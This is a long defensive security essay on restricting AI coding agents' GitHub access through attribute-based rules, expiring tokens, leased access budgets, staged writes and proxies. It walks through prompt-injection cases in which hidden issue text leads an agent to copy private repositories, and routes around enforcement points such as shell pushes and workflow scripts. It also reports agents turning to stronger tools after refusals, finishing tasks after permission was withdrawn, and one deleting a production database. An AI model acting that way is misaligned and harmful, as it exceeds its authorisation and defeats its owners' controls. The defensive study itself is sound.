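| Progent | A model, for each task | The call's arguments | Deny | 39.9% and 1.0% (AgentDojo, GPT-4o) |
| MetaPermit | People, in advance | A model, for each call | Deny | 26.49% and 0% (AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B) |
| SEAgent | People, in advance | Labels set in advance, plus a record of the session | Allow | 39.14% and 0% (AgentDojo) |

The systems ran under different conditions, so the last column can't be used to rank them. The results do suggest that rules checked outside the agent's model can stop most of the injections in these benchmarks. It is less certain how much useful work these rules also block, and the only results on GitHub tasks are discouraging.

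### Attributes the agent cannot influence

A rule is only as good as the values it receives. For the build fix, each of the four attributes needs a source that an injected instruction can't change:

| Attribute | Safe source | Unsafe source |
|---|---|---|
| The task's repository | The user's choice, recorded before the agent reads anything | The agent's statement of what it is working on |
| Branch | The request that the enforcement point will forward | The agent's summary of the request |
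| Path | The list of files in the commits, with each path simplified | The file the agent says it changed |
| Private data read | A log that the enforcement point keeps, with visibility from GitHub | The agent's memory of what it has read |

The agent chooses the branch and the path. This is harmless as long as the enforcement point checks the same values that GitHub will act on. If a push contains five files, all five have to pass the check.

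The first attribute is the hardest to get right. Users write "fix the failing build" without naming a repository in any fixed format, so a person has to select it or a model has to infer it. A model that sees only the user's words can infer the wrong repository, but a stranger can't influence its choice. This is why Progent creates the first policy before the agent reads anything else.

Attributes that depend on outside text are much weaker. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defense in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone and another processes untrusted text. A smart home owner asked the agent to grant access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message. CaMeL followed its plan correctly and gave the attacker access, because the user's request had made the message the source of the ID.

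Ma and colleagues tried to manipulate MetaPermit's attributes directly by giving the model 95 malicious calls together with injected text that explained the rules and asked for favorable answers. The risk attribute changed to the attacker's preferred value in 16.8% of cases, but none of the calls was permitted, because the attributes for the tool and its arguments did not change.

Two of the five attributes depend only on the user's request, so injected text should not affect them, yet they changed in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. This could be random variation, but injected text could also have caused it, because a single prompt produces all five answers and that prompt contains the tool results. Asking about those two attributes in a separate prompt, without the tool results, would rule out the second explanation.

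People can also be tempted to change correct labels that are inconvenient. Both of SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank occurred when the agent used Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues had labelled Wikipedia's output untrustworthy, but they suggest labelling it trusted in real use. That would stop the false alarms, but the original label was accurate because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

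A session record needs a clear end too. If the record of private reads is never cleared, the agent will eventually be unable to write anything. If someone clears the record but not the agent's context, the agent still has the private data and the rule no longer applies. SEAgent clears both after each user request. When it brings an earlier item back into the context, it restores that item's place in the graph. A coding agent would also need a clean working directory, because notes in a file can outlast both the record and the context.

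### Every route has to pass the check

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also describes the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. An enforcement point that covers only some of an agent's routes to GitHub doesn't meet this requirement.

Coding agents usually have a shell. If the GitHub token is in an environment variable or a settings file, the agent can push to A's main branch with one Git command or call GitHub's API with `curl`. Both requests bypass the MCP server, so an enforcement point there can't check them. An attacker could inject an instruction to use the shell, or the agent might use it on its own after a refusal. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some agents turned to more powerful tools when ordinary ones failed.

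Shi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in proxy mode, one of Progent's two modes. In this mode, the user redirects the agent's connections through Progent without changing the agent, which can't protect built-in tools that bypass the MCP connection. When they tested proxy mode with the coding agent OpenHands, about 1% of attacks succeeded. However, the benchmark's tools all ran through MCP, so the test did not measure whether proxy mode stops an attack that uses a built-in shell.

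In library mode, a developer adds Progent to the agent's own code, which lets it check built-in tools as well. A shell call is still hard to judge because its only useful argument is a line of text such as `make release`, which doesn't name the repository, branch or files that the command will change. A pattern could block `git push`, but the agent might put the same command in a script and run the script.

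The log of private reads has the same gap. A developer's laptop may hold local copies of several private repositories, and an agent that opens one of them with `cat` makes no request to GitHub. The attribute `private_read` stays false, so the third request in the worked example is allowed.

To close these routes, the user has to run the agent in a sandbox that contains only A, keep the raw token out of it (for example, in a separate program that adds the token to approved requests), and block other network connections to GitHub. One route remains even then, because the agent can push an edited script that a workflow runs. The script's requests come from GitHub's machines with the workflow's own token. The user can limit that token in the permissions block, but the requests won't pass through the enforcement point.

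### Who writes and debugs the rules?

The running example would need 150 closely fitted roles, but the build-fix rule alone covers all 50 repositories because it compares the repository in the request with the repository in the task. Adding a repository therefore doesn't require a new rule.

Attribute-based rules shift the work to assigning attributes. Some attributes are already available, since GitHub records which repositories are private, but others require manual work. Under SEAgent's scheme, the 40 or so tools in the running example would need five labels each, or about 200 values, and someone would have to review them whenever a tool changed. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and people correct them, which they say kept the manual work small.

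Hu and colleagues warn that large ABAC systems can become complex, since they need software to manage attributes and distribute policies. They chose not to compare ABAC's costs with those of other methods, so their guide doesn't show whether rules or roles take less work. For one developer with one kind of agent task, a short rule is probably easier to maintain than dozens of roles, but a company that already has well-kept roles would be adding a second system.

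Attribute rules are harder to audit than roles because who can write to A depends on the task, the branch and the session's history, so the answer changes from minute to minute. MetaPermit is easier to inspect than most because a reviewer can read all 96 combinations, but the reviewer can't tell from the rules which combination the model will choose for a particular call.

Small mistakes in a rule can be serious. The branch pattern `agent/`, without the `^` that ties it to the start of the name, also accepts `release/agent/x`. The path `docs/../.github/workflows/build.yml` passes a check that only looks for `docs/` at the start, though it leads to a file in `.github/workflows`. If a rule is missing, Progent and MetaPermit block the agent by default, and somebody notices, but SEAgent lets the call through.

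The user can save the three requests from the worked example, with the expected decisions, and rerun them after every edit. A comparison like Progent's would also help catch accidental expansions of access. After someone changes a rule, a solver could report whether the new version allows anything the old one didn't.

Refusals should come with a reason. Ma and colleagues reran 70 cases in which MetaPermit had blocked at least one call. Agents completed 60% of the tasks when the refusal explained which condition had failed, 53% after a bare "denied", and 50% after no message. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense, because an agent that knows it may write only to `agent/` branches can rename its branch and try again.

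Exceptions also need maintenance. Some of SEAgent's rules can prompt the user instead of denying a call. If the user answers "always allow this pattern", SEAgent adds a permanent rule that takes priority over the general ones. A user in a hurry could gradually remove much of the protection this way, and nothing in the design makes these exceptions expire.

### Combining rules with roles and tokens

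If attribute rules are to set the inner limit within a role, each request has to pass both:

$$\text{Allowed} = \text{Allowed}_{\text{role}} \cap \text{Allowed}_{\text{rules}}.$$

Progent has a version of this, with generic policies that people write once and that apply to every task. It checks the generic policy first, and if that policy forbids a call, the task's policy can't permit it. But if the generic policy allows a call, Progent accepts it without checking the task's policy, so the two layers don't form a true intersection. A generic rule that allows all file reading would therefore leave the private repositories readable during a task that concerns only A.

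If the generic policy has no rule for a call, only the task's policy applies. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policies never allow more than the generic policy does, but under their procedure this is true only for calls the generic policy explicitly forbids. If Progent's generic policy is meant to act like a role, it should therefore consist entirely of prohibitions.

The user can build much of the outer layer from GitHub's own controls. An installation token limited to repository A enforces the first condition of the build-fix rule. A branch rule that stops the agent's app from changing the main branch enforces the most important part of the second, and withholding the Workflows permission enforces the third. GitHub applies these limits even if the agent finds the token and uses it from a shell, so it makes sense to enforce as much of the rule as possible through GitHub.

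The fourth condition has no equivalent on GitHub. It depends entirely on the enforcement point, and it fails if the agent can reach private data, or GitHub itself, by a route that the enforcement point doesn't cover.

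## How much does it help to make access expire?

Roles and rules determine what an agent may do, but its credential often keeps working after the task is over. Making access expire sets a time when the credential stops working. On GitHub, lifetimes range from one hour for an app's installation token to no limit for a deploy key. BlueFlag reports that 99% of repository tokens have no expiry date, which suggests that most companies rely largely on permanent credentials.

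### Issuing a one-hour token

An app gets an installation token from GitHub in five steps:

1. The software that runs the agent signs a short statement of which app is asking, using the app's private key. GitHub (2024) allows this statement, a JSON web token, a life of at most ten minutes.
2. The software sends the statement to GitHub and names the installation, the repositories and the permissions it wants.
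3. GitHub checks the signature and compares the request with what the owner allowed when installing the app.
4. GitHub returns the token, along with its expiry time, permissions and repositories.
5. The token stops working after an hour, or earlier if the software revokes it through an endpoint that GitHub (2020) added to its API.

The agent should receive only the token. For the build fix in repository A, the software could revoke the repair token as soon as the pull request is open, so write access lasts perhaps six minutes instead of an hour. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, nobody can restore a revoked token, so the software has to request a new one if a reviewer asks for changes.

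GitHub runs these steps itself for GITHUB_TOKEN. The token can last as long as its job, up to six hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on the owner's.

Since April 2026, GitHub has been moving both kinds of token to a signed format of about 520 characters. GitHub (2026) warns that software expecting the old 40-character tokens may not recognise the new ones. An owner who uses a pattern to remove tokens from an agent's logs should check that it matches the new format, because any token it misses would appear in the logs in full.

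### Proving identity without a stored secret

Software must already have one credential before it can request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox and proposes two credentials. The first proves only which program is running. The second permits an action, and an issuer grants it after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. An app proves its identity with a private key, so someone has to store that key safely.

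A signed workload identity removes that stored key. A workload is a running program, such as a build job, and the platform it runs on confirms its identity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a draft internet standard that treats AI agents as workloads, not users. The paper also reports that version 1.21 of Vault, a program for storing secrets, lets an agent exchange such an identity directly for a Vault token.

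The software security company Chainguard runs Octo STS, an exchange service for GitHub, which it built because GitHub offered none. According to Chainguard's *Octo STS Overview*, an owner installs the service's app and saves a trust policy in the repository that the workload needs to reach. The workload sends its identity token to the service, which checks it against the policy and, if they match, returns a short-lived GitHub token. The policy lists who must have signed the identity token, which workload it must name and which permissions to grant. The example in Chainguard's *octo-sts* lets workflows on one repository's main branch read code and write to issues. The GitHub token lasts an hour by default, and Chainguard deliberately provides no way to refresh it.

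A company that doesn't want an outside service to issue its tokens can run Etsy's *github-app-sts*, which is based on the same idea.

The trust policy then needs protection. Octo STS typically reads it from the default branch, in a directory that GitHub's Workflows permission doesn't cover. If an agent with write access to A's contents can push to that branch, it can edit the policy and give itself any permission the app holds. A branch rule that stops the agent from pushing to the default branch prevents this.

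The identity also contains little information about the task. It may include a repository and a branch, but the issuer can't distinguish an issue summary from a build fix if both run from the same workflow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that no widely adopted vocabulary exists for describing an approved task in a form that servers can enforce. An owner can write one policy for each task, but if the agent can request tokens itself, an injected instruction can lead it to request a more powerful token than its task needs.

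### Two services that issue a token for each job

Buildkite runs software builds on its customers' machines, using a program that it calls an "agent" but that involves no language model. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes a token that can read the contents of one requested repository for an hour and cannot push. The private key never reaches the customer's machines. The feature is off by default, so companies keep using their existing SSH keys and personal tokens unless they turn it on.

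This token would suit the diagnosis stage of a build fix, but it only lets the agent download code. The agent would need another way to read the log of the failed run.

Ellipsis, a vendor of cloud coding agents, issues a token for each session. Its *Permissions* says that the token lasts an hour, covers only the repositories in the agent's sandbox and ends with the sandbox. The owner can narrow the token's permissions in a configuration file. In one example, an agent that rewrites pull request descriptions gets `contents: read` and `pull_requests: write`, so GitHub rejects any attempt to push code from the sandbox.

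Ellipsis downloads the repositories before the agent starts, using a separate credential that never enters the sandbox. This partly solves a problem with GitHub's tokens, which grant every listed permission on every listed repository. If the build fix needs private library L, the agent can have a copy of L on disk while its token covers only repository A. The agent can then read L and write to A but can't change L, though it could still copy L's code into A.

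Unless the owner edits the configuration, though, a short-lived Ellipsis token carries all of the installation's permissions on the sandbox's repositories.

### Three gains that come separately

That default shows why "short-lived" and "least privilege" shouldn't be used as synonyms. Expiry limits how long a leaked token works, and it can remove access that nobody uses any more. But fitting access to each task comes from requesting only the permissions that task needs, which the software could do with a token of any lifetime.

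| Arrangement | A leaked copy soon stops working | Unused access ends by itself | Access fits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained personal token for A that lasts a year | No | After a year | Only for some tasks |
| One-hour installation token with no limits in the request | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same token, renewed automatically all day | Yes | No | No |
| Separate one-hour tokens for diagnosis and repair | Yes | Yes | Closely |

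A one-hour token that leaks at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. A personal token with no expiry date keeps working until somebody notices the leak and revokes it.

Automatic renewal removes the second gain without any visible sign, because an idle agent keeps its access for as long as the program runs. GitHub offers programming libraries that request a new installation token whenever the old one expires, which is convenient for an app that runs all day. The app's own permissions don't expire either. If an owner adds a permission for one unusual build fix and forgets to remove it, every later token can include it.

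None of the three gains stops a prompt-injected agent from using a valid token. A one-hour limit on the user's broad classic token would not have prevented the attack through D's issues, because the agent reads the hostile text and acts on it within the same session.

### Access as a lease with a price

In the arrangements above, an owner or a program decides in advance how much access each stage needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system, elastic least privilege, in which the agent requests access as it works and the system deducts a charge for that access from a limited budget. Charging for access according to its risk goes back to a 2004 proposal for US intelligence agencies. Parkinson and colleagues add to it for agents by showing the model the charge before it chooses an action.

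The owner first sets a baseline, the access the agent always has, and an envelope, the most access it may get without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which defines the access the agent may never hold. The ceiling can forbid a single operation, such as deleting a repository, or a combination of properties, such as all three in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input ($U$), sensitive data ($S$) and an external or state-changing channel ($X$).

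A session that gains any of these three properties keeps it. If the agent reads private code and then gives up its access, the session still has property $S$ until someone discards the agent's context. Any subagents the agent starts also inherit the property.

An agent leases any access above the baseline from a credential issuer outside the model. The access ends when the lease runs out, when the agent releases it early or when the budget reaches zero. More powerful operations get shorter leases. The longest lease is $60/w$ minutes, where $w$ is the operation's power, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. An agent can therefore hold read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes.

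While it holds leases, the agent pays a cost per minute of

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g\, w_g .$$

The sum runs over all current leases $g$. The multiplier $s$, called stiffness, is $1/(1-\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties, $s = 1.5$, and with two, $s = 3$. A third would make $s$ infinite, so the issuer refuses the request without calculating a price. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, so a burst of requests raises the price.

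The budget refills steadily up to a maximum. Before granting a lease, the issuer checks that the budget would last ten minutes without refilling at the new total rate of use. If it wouldn't, the request goes to the owner, who may approve extra budget for that request only. If the agent leases the same access in task after task, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline.

The budget gives the owner a firm bound. Take a period of $T$ minutes, multiply each lease's power by the minutes the agent holds it, and call the sum $W$. If $b$ is the budget at the start of the period, $r$ the refill rate and $\Delta$ any extra budget the owner approves, then

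$$W \le b + rT + \Delta .$$

This bound holds even if the model ignores the prices, because the issuer charges at least one budget unit per minute for each unit of power. Parkinson and colleagues note that any metered budget gives the same bound. Stiffness and rising prices only affect what the budget buys and what information the model receives.

### The build fix, charged by the minute

The running example has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. The baseline lets the agent read issues in A and D. Because strangers write those issues, every session starts with property $U$ and a stiffness of 1.5.

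At minute 40, the user asks for the build fix. The agent leases read access to A's code, which costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and requests write access. Writing to a public repository adds property $X$, which raises the stiffness to 3 for both leases. The second request also raises $h$ slightly, to about 1.22, so the cost becomes

$$3 \times (1 + 1.22 \times 3) \approx 14 \text{ units a minute.}$$

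The agent pushes the fix at minute 52 and releases both leases. The total is $6 \times 1.5 + 6 \times 14 = 93$ units, and the agent has write access for six minutes.

Parkinson and colleagues compare this with requesting both kinds of access at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes, which costs $12 \times 20 = 240$ units. The agent saved 147 units through two changes in its behaviour. If it had requested everything at the start but released it at minute 52, it would have paid 144 units, so releasing access promptly accounts for 96 of the units saved and waiting to request write access accounts for the other 51. A simple program that revokes a token when the pull request opens could achieve the larger saving without showing the model any prices.

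### The injected agent and the ceiling

At minute 90, in a new session, the agent starts summarising D's issues and finds the stranger's hidden instruction. Two minutes later it starts leasing read access to the user's private repositories, one each minute. The session now has properties $U$ and $S$, so the stiffness is 3. The first lease costs 3.5 units a minute. By the eighth lease, the total is 49.3.

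At minute 96, the agent asks to open a pull request on D. Opening it would add property $X$, which the ceiling does not allow, so the issuer refuses the request regardless of the budget.

At minute 100, the agent requests a ninth repository. The budget has fallen to about 450 units, and ten minutes at the new rate would use nearly 590, so the request goes to the owner. The issuer combines it with the next 21 requests, and the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the agent loses all eight leases. When it tries to open another pull request at minute 125, the issuer refuses again because the session still has property $S$.

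The ceiling prevented the publication. The budget limited the agent to eight repositories, but the agent had access to each one for 11 to 18 minutes, which is ample time to copy it.

The budget would have achieved less against a more careful attacker, because the bound measures how long the agent holds access, not how much it reads. By the same formulas, an agent that requested one private repository a minute and released each after ten seconds could read all 48 in under an hour without exceeding its budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound limits exposure, not harm, and recommend that access whose misuse can't be undone fall under the ceiling or need approval each time.

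These figures come from a short simulation of a system that nobody has tested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to make the system's behaviour visible, and they scripted the agent to respond to prices. Their first open question is whether real models would do the same. The closest evidence is the experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, in which labels showing each tool's power mainly delayed agents' use of powerful tools.

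The guarantees also hold only if every route to GitHub goes through the issuer and someone has labelled the properties correctly. The ceiling, like the session condition in the build-fix rule, would block a repair that requires private library L unless the owner approved an exception.

### Seconds are enough

A token can't expire quickly enough to prevent damage done in seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. The company's coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and backups in 9 seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider. A one-hour token would have allowed that call at any time before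 it expired.

An attacker can sometimes use a stolen token even if it works for only about a second. The security company Praetorian found that CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine, publicly exposed a GitHub token. Praetorian's *CodeQLEAKED* reports that each exposed token worked for 1.022 seconds. Praetorian researcher John Stawinski showed that this was long enough to push code to CodeQL's own repository, through which an attacker could gain access to private repositories that use CodeQL. Praetorian's *Unpacking CodeQLEAKED* reports that GitHub fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

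This case shows why a short lifetime should not be treated as a substitute for a narrow scope. The exposed token could write to a repository that many others trusted. A read-only token would have been far less useful to an attacker, even if it had lasted all day.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Short lifetimes also interrupt legitimate work. In an old forum thread, *Github token lifetime?*, a developer describes a build that failed after 75 minutes with the message "Bad credentials" because its token had expired. GitHub now keeps GITHUB_TOKEN valid for longer jobs. For jobs of more than 24 hours on the owner's machines, GitHub suggests a personal access token or another method. An owner who chooses a personal access token gives the most durable credential to the agents that run longest.

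The software can instead request a new token during the task. This is safe if a separate program does it after checking that the task is still running, but much less safe if the agent can renew its own access. When a GitHub App acts for a user, its access token lasts eight hours, but the refresh token issued with it lasts six months, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. In the interview with Help Net Security, Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret."

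A refresh token works only once, and using it also cancels the old access token. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the real app's next refresh will fail, which could alert the owner. Thakker would also tie each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere.

### When revocation takes effect

A credential revoked before it expires can keep working until the revocation reaches every server. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created and deleted a Google API key in each of ten trials, sending three to five requests a second until the key stopped working. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. Google's service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds, so long delays aren't inevitable at that scale. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened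 the report as a top-priority bug.

Leon didn't test GitHub's tokens, so a repository owner shouldn't assume a delay of either 5 seconds or 23 minutes. The delay matters for elastic least privilege because its leases can be shorter than GitHub's one-hour tokens. To end a shorter lease on time, the issuer would have to revoke the token early or put a proxy in front of GitHub that stops forwarding requests. With a 16-minute delay, the build fix's six minutes of write access could become 22.

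Automatic expiry also covers credentials that people miss when they revoke access by hand. On March 1, 2026, the maintainers of the security scanner Trivy replaced their credentials after an intrusion. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, later found that some old ones still worked, and the attacker used the remaining access on March 19 to publish a malicious release. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took several days, during which the attacker could have used a working token to collect the new secrets.

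Revocation can also fail because the component that makes the change never checks for it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, had agents fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and publish the result. The owner withdrew the permission to publish to production after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code and its destination hadn't changed, all 12 publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through without permission. When the service rechecked the permission in the same step as the write, none did, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test environment for which it had separate permission.

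The second result was guaranteed by the design of the service, but the first shows that an agent won't necessarily notice that its permission has gone. In a larger set of 18 tasks, the owner withdrew approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authorisation:

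| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

A notice helped every model, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool well. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.

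GitHub checks the token on each request, so it should reject a push once the revocation has taken effect. But telling the agent to stop the build fix doesn't revoke the token, so the software that runs the agent has to revoke it when the user cancels.

### What remains after access ends

Expiry doesn't remove what the agent has already read. In the injection example, the code from eight private repositories stays in the agent's context after the leases end, and the agent could expose it if it later gets permission to write publicly. This is why Parkinson and colleagues keep property $S$ attached to the session.

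Injected instructions can also persist. Thakker warns that a hijacked agent may write one into its memory or a shared configuration file, where the next session, which has a fresh token, will read it. Recovery then requires cleaning everything the agent could write to, as well as revoking its credentials.

Temporary access can create permanent access. An agent with administrative rights on repository A for five minutes could add a deploy key that never expires. With permission to edit workflow files, it could add a workflow that runs every night with a new token. A short lease does little to limit permissions like these, so the owner should leave them out of the envelope.

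## Can an agent change a repository without holding write access?

An agent with write access for only six minutes can still push anything its token allows during that time. A staged write removes that access, because the agent only requests the change and a separate component makes it. In the interview with Help Net Security, Thakker similarly says that an agent working on infrastructure can propose a change, but that applying it should require a separate permission.

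GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product based on this idea, entered public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). An owner writes the agent's instructions in a Markdown file, using plain language, with settings at the top. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow.

### Three jobs with different permissions

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall that only lets it reach listed domains. It reads GitHub through a read-only MCP server. A second MCP server offers tools such as `create_pull_request`. When the agent calls one of these tools, the server checks the format of the call and adds it to a file of requests, without changing anything on GitHub.

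When the agent exits, a detection job examines the file. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this job as a second AI agent instructed to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's scope. It receives the requests, the code changes and the original prompt. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops before writing anything.

The remaining requests go to a third job, which has write permission and runs ordinary code with no language model. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out its steps in order:

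1. Check that each request has the right format.
2. Count the requests of each type and reject them if there are too many.
3. Sanitise the text, for example by removing hidden comments.
4. Remove links to domains that are not on the owner's list.
5. Check that the agent may write to the repository it named.
6. Fill in references to items that the same run creates, such as a new issue's number.
7. Call GitHub's API.

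A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches the API. For the build fix in repository A, the jobs need these permissions:

| Job | Permissions on A | Runs a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `contents: read`, `actions: read` | Yes |
| Detection | None | Yes |
| Write | `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` | No |

### Configuring the build fix

The user in the running example could put these settings at the top of the workflow file:

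```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  actions: read

safe-outputs:
  report-failure-as-issue: false
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    target-repo: "owner/A"
    base-branch: main
    draft: true
    fallback-as-issue: false
    allowed-files: ["src/**"]
    max-patch-files: 5
```

The first block limits what the agent can read. The second lists the types of change it may request, which GitHub calls safe outputs. Here the agent may request one pull request, in A only, that changes at most five files, all in `src/`. The pull request is always a draft, whatever the agent asks for. Without the `fallback-as-issue` line, the write job would also need permission to create issues, because it would open an issue when it couldn't open a pull request.

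According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow without a `safe-outputs` block can still create one issue per run unless the owner sets `create-issue: false`.

Suppose the build log shows a fault in `src/parser.py`. The agent edits its own copy of the file, runs the tests, commits the change locally and calls `create_pull_request`. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes what happens next. The workflow exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file listing the changes. After the detection job approves the patch, the write job downloads the latest version of repository A, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request. If someone has changed the same lines in the meantime, the write job starts the branch from the older version that the agent worked on and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

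Suppose the agent has also read an injected instruction to publish code in D. If it requests a pull request there, the request fails at the fifth step. A request to comment on an issue also fails because the system blocks any type of output the owner has not listed, as GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance explains. If the agent tries `git push` from its shell, GitHub rejects the push because the agent has no credential that can write.

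The `allowed-files` line also lets the write job reject any patch that changes a file outside `src/`, a restriction that GitHub's push rulesets can't enforce in a public repository such as A.

Another check, on by default, blocks changes to files that could affect later builds or agents: dependency lists, instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, and everything in `.github/`. This will sometimes block a legitimate repair. If the build fails because `pyproject.toml` specifies the wrong version of a library, the user has to add that file to `allowed-files` and relax the protection to allow the fix. As a compromise, the `fallback-to-issue` setting makes the write job open an issue so that a person can apply the change.

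### Credential proxies

Even an agent without write access needs a key for its language model, and it may need tokens for its MCP servers. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps these secrets in credential proxies, which add them to the agent's requests before forwarding them, so the agent never has access to the secrets. One proxy holds the language model key, and a gateway holds the MCP tokens.

A proxy could also attach a write token to the agent's pushes. This prevents the agent from leaking the token, and Thakker points out that it is the only way to keep a key from the agent when a service requires permanent keys. But each push still takes effect immediately. Thakker calls a proxy that forwards every request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions." The agent behind such a proxy holds no credential, but its effective authority $E$ still includes everything the token allows.

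The proxy therefore needs rules about which requests to serve. For the build fix, it might accept only requests to A that push code or open a pull request. But a Git push names its branch in the body of the request, so a proxy that checks only the web address can't distinguish a push to `agent/fix-build` from a push to the main branch.

Another mistake is to use one credential for many agents. Thakker warns that the agents then look identical in the logs, so the owner can't tell which one made a suspicious push. As with a shared machine user, the token also needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so only the proxy's rules would stop an agent that summarises issues from pushing code.

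Thakker's preferred proxy checks which agent sent a request, gets a short-lived credential for that request alone and attaches it. The proxy should run on a different machine from the agent, because the agent may be able to access secrets stored on its own machine.

GitHub warns owners not to rely on its model proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. If the agent installs a malicious package while testing its repair, the package could probably send requests to the language model at the owner's expense, though it couldn't read the key.

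### Working from a fork

Open-source projects accepted changes from people without write access long before coding agents existed. An outside contributor forks the repository, pushes changes to the fork and opens a pull request. Someone with write access to the original repository then decides whether to merge it.

An agent can work the same way. GitHub doesn't let an account fork its own repository into the same account, so the user would give the agent a separate account with no role in A. As an outside contributor, the agent would need a classic token, which is broad but less dangerous here because the agent's account owns only the fork.

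This is simpler than a staged write, and the user doesn't have to trust a filtering job, because GitHub rejects the agent's pushes to A. However, nothing checks what the agent writes before it becomes visible. A fork of a public repository is public, so an agent that has read private code can publish it with one push. Its account can also comment on any public repository that accepts comments from strangers, including D.

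| | Credential proxy with a write token | Fork | Staged write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent push to A? | Yes, within the proxy's rules | No | No |
| When do its changes become public? | When the proxy forwards them | When it pushes to the fork | After the checks |
| Are there limits on files and number of changes? | Only if the proxy enforces them | No | Yes |
| What access do workflows have when they test the proposal? | Whatever A's workflow grants | Normally read-only | Whatever A's workflow grants, if the tests start |

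The last row shows an advantage of forks. GitHub normally restricts workflows for a fork's pull request to read-only access, but it doesn't do this for a staged write because the new branch is in A itself.

The user could have the agent work in a fork without letting it read anything private. This is probably the easiest arrangement to set up safely for work on A and D that needs only public code.

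### Private data in an allowed output

A staged write controls where and how often the agent can write, but it has much less control over the content. If the build fix requires private library L, the user has to let the agent read L. The agent could then copy L's code into the pull request on A and still meet the limits on format, number and destination.

Sanitising would probably not catch a private function, which contains no password and looks like any other code. The write job looks for links to unlisted domains and for text that resembles a password or token. GitHub judges its own masking to be highly effective for secrets that the owner has registered, and its pattern matching to be moderately effective, since new formats can get past it.

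Limits on the number of requests don't help much either. A single issue can contain 65,000 characters, which is about 1,600 lines of code at 40 characters a line.

GitHub has a separate guard against moving private data into public places. It is on by default for workflows in private repositories. An owner can switch it off, but the compiler's strict mode rejects any workflow that tries to disable it. The specification describes the guard for workflows in private repositories, so it may not cover a workflow in public repository A with extra access to L.

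Failure reports can also expose text that the agent wrote. By default, when a run fails, GitHub opens an issue that can include a short explanation from the agent. GitHub removes known secrets and labels the explanation as unverified, but other private text could remain. The configuration above turns off these issues, but the explanation can still appear in the run summary, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

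### Code that gains privilege later

The write job handles the agent's patch only as text, but when a workflow runs the patched code, that code gets the workflow's privileges, just as an edited test script would. If the patch adds hostile code to `src/parser.py`, any workflow that tests the parser will run that code. After someone merges the patch, the release workflow may run the code too, perhaps with permission to publish packages. The agent's effective authority therefore depends on every workflow that will ever run its code.

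File restrictions reduce this risk but don't remove it. GitHub's default list of protected files covers `.github/` and common dependency files, but not a `Makefile` or a script in a `release/` directory. The user's `allowed-files` line excludes both, but it can't exclude the program's source code, because the agent has to repair it.

Workflows can't use GITHUB_TOKEN to start other workflows, which gives some protection before merging because the tests don't run on the agent's pull request. According to GitHub's *Triggering CI*, to have the tests start automatically, an owner has to give the write job another token with write access to contents. The tests then run the agent's code before anyone has read it, so the testing workflow should have a read-only token and no access to release secrets.

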